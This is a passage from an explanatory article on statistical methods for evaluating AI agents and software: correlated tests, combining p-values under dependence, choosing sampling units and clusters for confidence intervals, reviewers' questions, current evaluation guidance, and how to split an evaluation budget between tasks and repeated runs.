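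| Tests without a failure | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

Confidence rises at first because early successes count against the less reliable system with independent tests. But even a system that fails on average once in 100,000 demands has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests. If all the tests have the same outcome, the chance of passing them all is at least 99.99%. A very long run of successes is therefore evidence that the tests are dependent.

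The falling confidence is in the failure rate over all conditions, not in the next test. If all tests really have the same outcome, one success means that every later test under the same conditions will succeed too. Salako and Zhao suggest that the distinction could matter in practice if, for example, the tests are easier than real use or the checking procedure misses failures. More tests of the same kind would not rule out either problem, so the assessor has to investigate them separately.

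Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that confidence does not collapse if the assessor allows some probability θ that the software has no faults. If the probability of positive dependence is φ, confidence approaches about θ / (θ + φ). With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the limit is 93%. This assumption may suit simple protection software but would be hard to justify for systems that rely on machine learning, such as self-driving cars.

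The companion paper also finds that a few failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would. A single failure followed by successes rules out the possibility that all tests have the same outcome, so later successes become informative again. But each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst-case prior for a bound on the failure rate differs from the worst-case prior for the chance of no failures in the next m demands. An assessor therefore cannot reuse one conservative prior for every claim in a safety report. For self-driving cars, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes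 an approach that starts with limited claims. Developers deploy the cars in stages, support each stage with a conservative bound for a limited future period, and use evidence from safe operation to tighten the bound for the next stage.

### Combining p-values under any dependence

An analyst may also have several tests of one claim whose dependence on one another is unknown. Suppose five teams evaluate the same agent with overlapping sets of scenarios, and each calculates a p-value for the claim that its success rate exceeds 60%. Fisher's classic method combines p-values by multiplying them, but this requires independence. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, study methods that are valid under any dependence. With K p-values, each of these is a valid combined p-value:

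- K times the smallest (the Bonferroni method)
- 2 times the arithmetic mean
- e (about 2.72) times the geometric mean
- 2 times the median, for even K

In general, the arithmetic mean of the p-values must be multiplied by at least 2 to give a valid p-value. The table applies three of the methods to two invented sets of results.

| Five p-values | 5 × smallest | 2 × arithmetic mean | e × geometric mean | Fisher, if independent |
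|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 in all five | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.054 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.012 |

When all five teams get a p-value of 0.02, no method that is valid under every kind of dependence can produce a combined p-value below 0.02, because the five results might be copies of a single result. Agreement between the teams is strong evidence only if their tests are at least partly independent.

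Vovk and Wang compared the methods in simulations in which the tests shared some observations and the remaining observations were correlated. The Bonferroni method worked best when tests were nearly independent, and the arithmetic and geometric means had more power when tests were very similar. The geometric mean did well in most cases. The analyst has to choose the method before seeing the p-values, because picking the smallest result afterwards would produce too many false positives. If some teams ran much larger evaluations, the analyst can use a weighted arithmetic mean. The multiplier is still 2 as long as no team has more than half the weight.

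These methods allow for dependence between the tests, but each p-value must be valid by itself. If all five teams used the same faulty grader and ignored its effect, all five p-values would be too small, and combining them would not correct the error.

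## Writing down and defending the dependence model

Analysts can calculate how strong the dependence could be before a result no longer held, but they still have to choose one dependence model for the main interval and persuade readers that it is reasonable. They cannot prove the model right from the scores, so their argument has to rest mostly on how the evaluators chose and ran the tasks.

### The parts of the argument

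A defensible argument states:

1. the claim, with the population and conditions it covers
2. the sampling unit, and how many units the data contain
3. the reason for treating the units as independent
4. evidence that could have shown they were not
5. the threats that remain
6. how far the interval moves if the assumption fails.

Suppose the evaluators drew the 12 environments in the running data set at random from a list of 200 office applications. The claim is about the average success rate over that list, so the sampling unit is the environment. The evaluators can defend the independence assumption by citing the random draw and the fresh sandbox for every run.

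A check is evidence only if it could have had a different result. The log search meets this condition because it could have turned up a cache or document that two environments shared. So does the comparison of groupings, in which the standard error rose from 3.4 to 5.1 points, ruling out the scenario as the unit. Comparing the first half of the campaign with the second would not be evidence against a grader fault that lasted throughout, because the two halves would look alike whether or not the fault existed.

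The main remaining threat is that all the runs shared one grader and one set of servers. If such conditions make the success rate vary between campaigns with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin grows from 11.2 to about 12.3 points.

### Strong and weak reasons for independence

The strongest reasons for a dependence model describe how the data came about, and a reader can check them without looking at the scores. The best reason is random sampling. Some of the 12 applications may come from the same vendor, but this doesn't matter for a claim about the list they were randomly drawn from. It would matter if the evaluators had picked the applications by judgement. The margin would then be about 15 points if the sample contained two applications from each of six vendors and the true success rates of a vendor's two applications had a correlation of 0.5.

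Few evaluators can justify assuming independence by saying that they sampled their tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to select tasks, and 7.0% used it alone. Tasks could also be linked through their sources, since 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% generated data with language models.

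Isolated execution is a strong reason to believe that runs did not affect one another, provided someone has verified the isolation. The 1,200 agents that METR investigated, for example, were supposed to be isolated. Separate sandboxes can also compete for the same machine's resources. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns that running tasks in parallel can hit resource limits, particularly with sandboxes. Isolation also does not remove dependence that comes from a document or template two tasks shared from the start.

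A shared template is unlikely if records show that a different person or team wrote each environment's scenarios, using different materials. The records should also show whether the writers used the same language model to draft their scenarios.

Other reasons are common but weak:

- **Different names.** Items with different names can come from one source record, as the developers of JudgeSense discovered in their own data. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), which studies comparisons between all pairs of agents on a benchmark, lists its own reliance on grouping by name among its limitations.
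- **A low observed correlation.** The estimate is imprecise when there are few groups, and it misses any shock that reaches every run.
- **A large number of runs.** Extra runs do not make the groups any more independent.

### The finished report

The analyst should choose the main claim before calculating any intervals, because once they see the results they may be tempted to lead with the narrowest interval. Here the main claim is about new environments, and the other rows are for readers with different needs.

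| Claim about the success rate | Sampling unit | Main assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New environments from the list, under the conditions of this campaign | Environment (12) | Environments are independent draws | 58.8% to 81.2% |
| New environments, under varying conditions | Environment (12) | As above, and conditions shift success by a standard deviation of 3 points | 57.7% to 82.3% |
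| New scenarios in the 12 tested environments | Scenario (60) | Scenarios in an environment are independent draws | 64.4% to 75.6% |
| The same 60 scenarios, run again under the same conditions | Run (1,200) | Runs of a scenario do not affect one another | 67.8% to 72.2% |

A decision-maker could use this paragraph:

> The agent succeeded in 70% of 1,200 runs in 12 office applications drawn at random from a list of 200. Its average success rate over the whole list is probably between 59% and 81%. Ordinary changes in servers or grading could widen that range by about one percentage point at each end. The test is good evidence that the agent succeeds more often than it fails, but it does not show that the agent meets a 65% target. Success in individual applications ranged from 37% to 90%, so anyone who wants to use the agent in one application should test it there first. Testing more applications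 would narrow the range, but repeating the same scenarios would hardly help.

The figure of 3 points for changing conditions is itself an assumption, which earlier campaigns would have to support.

### A reviewer's questions

The order of these questions matters because a well-calculated interval is of little use if it applies to a different claim from the one in the headline.

| Question | Sign of a problem in a published report |
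|---|---|
| What would change if someone repeated the evaluation? | The conclusion is about "agents" or "software tasks" in general, and the report describes no population |
| How many independent units are there? | The report gives the number of runs or questions but not of scenarios, passages or environments |
| What do the units share? | The groups come from item names, or the report doesn't mention sources, templates or users |
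| Does the interval match the unit? | The margin equals 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), with n the total number of runs |
| Are there enough groups, of similar size? | The multiplier is 1.96 with a dozen groups, or one group holds most of the data |
| When did the analyst choose the groups? | Only one of several plausible groupings appears, or a non-significant test is the reason for using small groups |
| What reached every observation? | There was one campaign with one grader, and the claim covers other conditions |
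| How much dependence would overturn the conclusion? | There is no second interval and no breaking point |

A reviewer can calculate from the fourth row that a success rate of 70% and a margin of 2.6 points imply 1,200 independent observations, regardless of what the text says about environments. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error that assuming independence can cause, using a test in which 16 language models attempted 99 programming problems five times each. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on the same 99.

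*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) also recommends choosing groups early. It replays completed benchmarks to find how few tasks would have led to the same decision, and advises evaluators to fix the grouping before the replay and report it with the result.

A good answer can be short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents, deals with several of these questions in a few lines. It states that work sessions are nested in code repositories, reports intraclass correlations of 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153 for the three main outcomes, and therefore clusters the standard errors by repository. It also explains that it does not use a mixed-effects model because the model converged unreliably on such skewed outcomes.

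### What guidance and software now require

Current guidance is much clearer about how to report uncertainty than about how to report groups. In NIST's AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues conclude that no single formula suits every evaluation, and that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Following this advice amounts to writing down a dependence model.

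NIST released a draft of its more practical guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, the last of which covers analysing and reporting results. The draft, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), names two sources of variation, the random sampling of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items, and warns that prompt format and task conditions may add variation that the analysis leaves out. In the running data set, an analyst who allowed only for runs and scenarios would omit the differences between environments, which account for about two-thirds of the variance of the average.

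*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It recommends reporting standard errors or intervals and using power analysis to choose the number of items. Power analysis calculates how many observations are needed to detect an effect of a given size. The guidance's closest reference to dependence is a remark that more diverse items reduce the risk of "shared idiosyncrasies" affecting the results.

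*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its summary checklist covers the number of items, the number of runs, measures of uncertainty, and the conditions that would falsify the report's conclusions. It has no question about groups, so a report on the 1,200 runs with a margin of 2.6 points could satisfy the statistical items. A conference checklist reproduced in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) goes further by requiring authors to state which factors of variability their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and what they assumed. If an author answers "chance variation between runs", readers can tell that the interval does not cover new tasks.

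The analyst has to choose the groups that suit the claim, but software then makes the calculation easy. By default, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, averages repeated runs of a task before it calculates a standard error, and then treats the tasks as independent (UK AISI, *Scoring Metrics*). For the running data set, this would give a t-interval with a margin of about 7 points. If the analyst names the environment as the cluster, Inspect uses 11 degrees of freedom and the margin is about 11 points. If the analyst switches off the averaging and names no cluster, the margin would be 2.6 points.

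Practice lags well behind the guidance. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, and the figure is approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. Arawjo reports that almost no tools for running small evaluations quantify uncertainty, and includes ChainForge, Arawjo's own earlier tool, in the criticism. There seems to be no comparable count of how many evaluations report the number of groups. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* also leaves open how often published agent comparisons treat pairs as independent.

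### Wide intervals and the evaluation budget

Many developers would object that an interval from 59% to 81% is useless. They have to decide whether to release an agent or which of two to buy, and if valid intervals rarely let them decide, they will go back to comparing raw scores. Some evidence supports this objection. With correctly clustered intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking.

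But reporting a narrower interval would not better inform the developers' decisions. The wide one is already enough to settle some questions, such as whether the agent succeeds more than half the time. Developers can often estimate the difference between two agents on the same tasks much more precisely than either agent's success rate. The width also shows where to spend the next part of the budget. In the table, environments are random and the margins use the t multiplier.

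| Design | Environments | Scenarios | Runs | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 60 | 1,200 | 11.2 |
| Twice the runs of each scenario | 12 | 60 | 2,400 | 11.0 |
| Twice the scenarios in each environment | 12 | 120 | 2,400 | 10.2 |
| Twice the environments | 24 | 120 | 2,400 | 7.4 |
| Twice the environments, one run of each scenario | 24 | 120 | 120 | 10.2 |

The last design has a tenth of the original runs and still gives a narrower interval.

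Experiments on real benchmarks support the same conclusion. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%, because models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and that shifting the budget towards items and prompt variants roughly halved the error. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced allocation of tasks over nine agent benchmarks would rank models about as reliably as the full set, at a cost of about $19,000 instead of more than $47,000.

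Repeats help more when many tasks are of middling difficulty. In an example by Miller, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unlimited repeats would remove two-thirds of the variance, narrowing the interval by 42%.

New tasks also cost more than new runs, sometimes far more. Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per problem that minimises the variance for a fixed budget:

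best number of runs = √( (variance between runs / variance between problems) × (cost of a problem / cost of a run) )

On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 runs. Applied to scenarios within the environments of the running data set, the formula gives 20 runs per scenario as the best choice only if creating a scenario costs as much as 114 runs. By the same reasoning, five scenarios per environment are best if setting up an environment costs 12.5 times as much as creating a scenario. Rough cost estimates are enough. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if problems cost a tenth of what a five-run design assumes, the interval would be only 9% wider than the best possible.

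Some repeats are worth keeping because they let the analyst calculate the interval for the fixed set of tasks and work out whether more repeats would help. Neither is possible with a single run of each task because, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, the evaluator cannot tell whether another run would give the same result. Zhou and colleagues find that a pilot with two or three runs per problem is enough.

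The other reason to repeat runs is that the user may care about consistency, which can't be measured from a single run of each task. Researchers at Princeton University, who ran each task five times, argue that multiple runs should be a basic requirement. Two agents with a 70% success rate can differ greatly in how useful they are if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably, because a user can work around only the first kind of failure.

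The advice to buy more environments doesn't help when no more are available. A company that uses only these 12 applications should treat them as fixed and spend its budget on new scenarios. Doubling the scenarios in each environment would reduce that margin from 5.6 to 4.0 points. An evaluator who can access only 12 applications but wants to make a claim about other software has to accept the wide interval or make a narrower claim.
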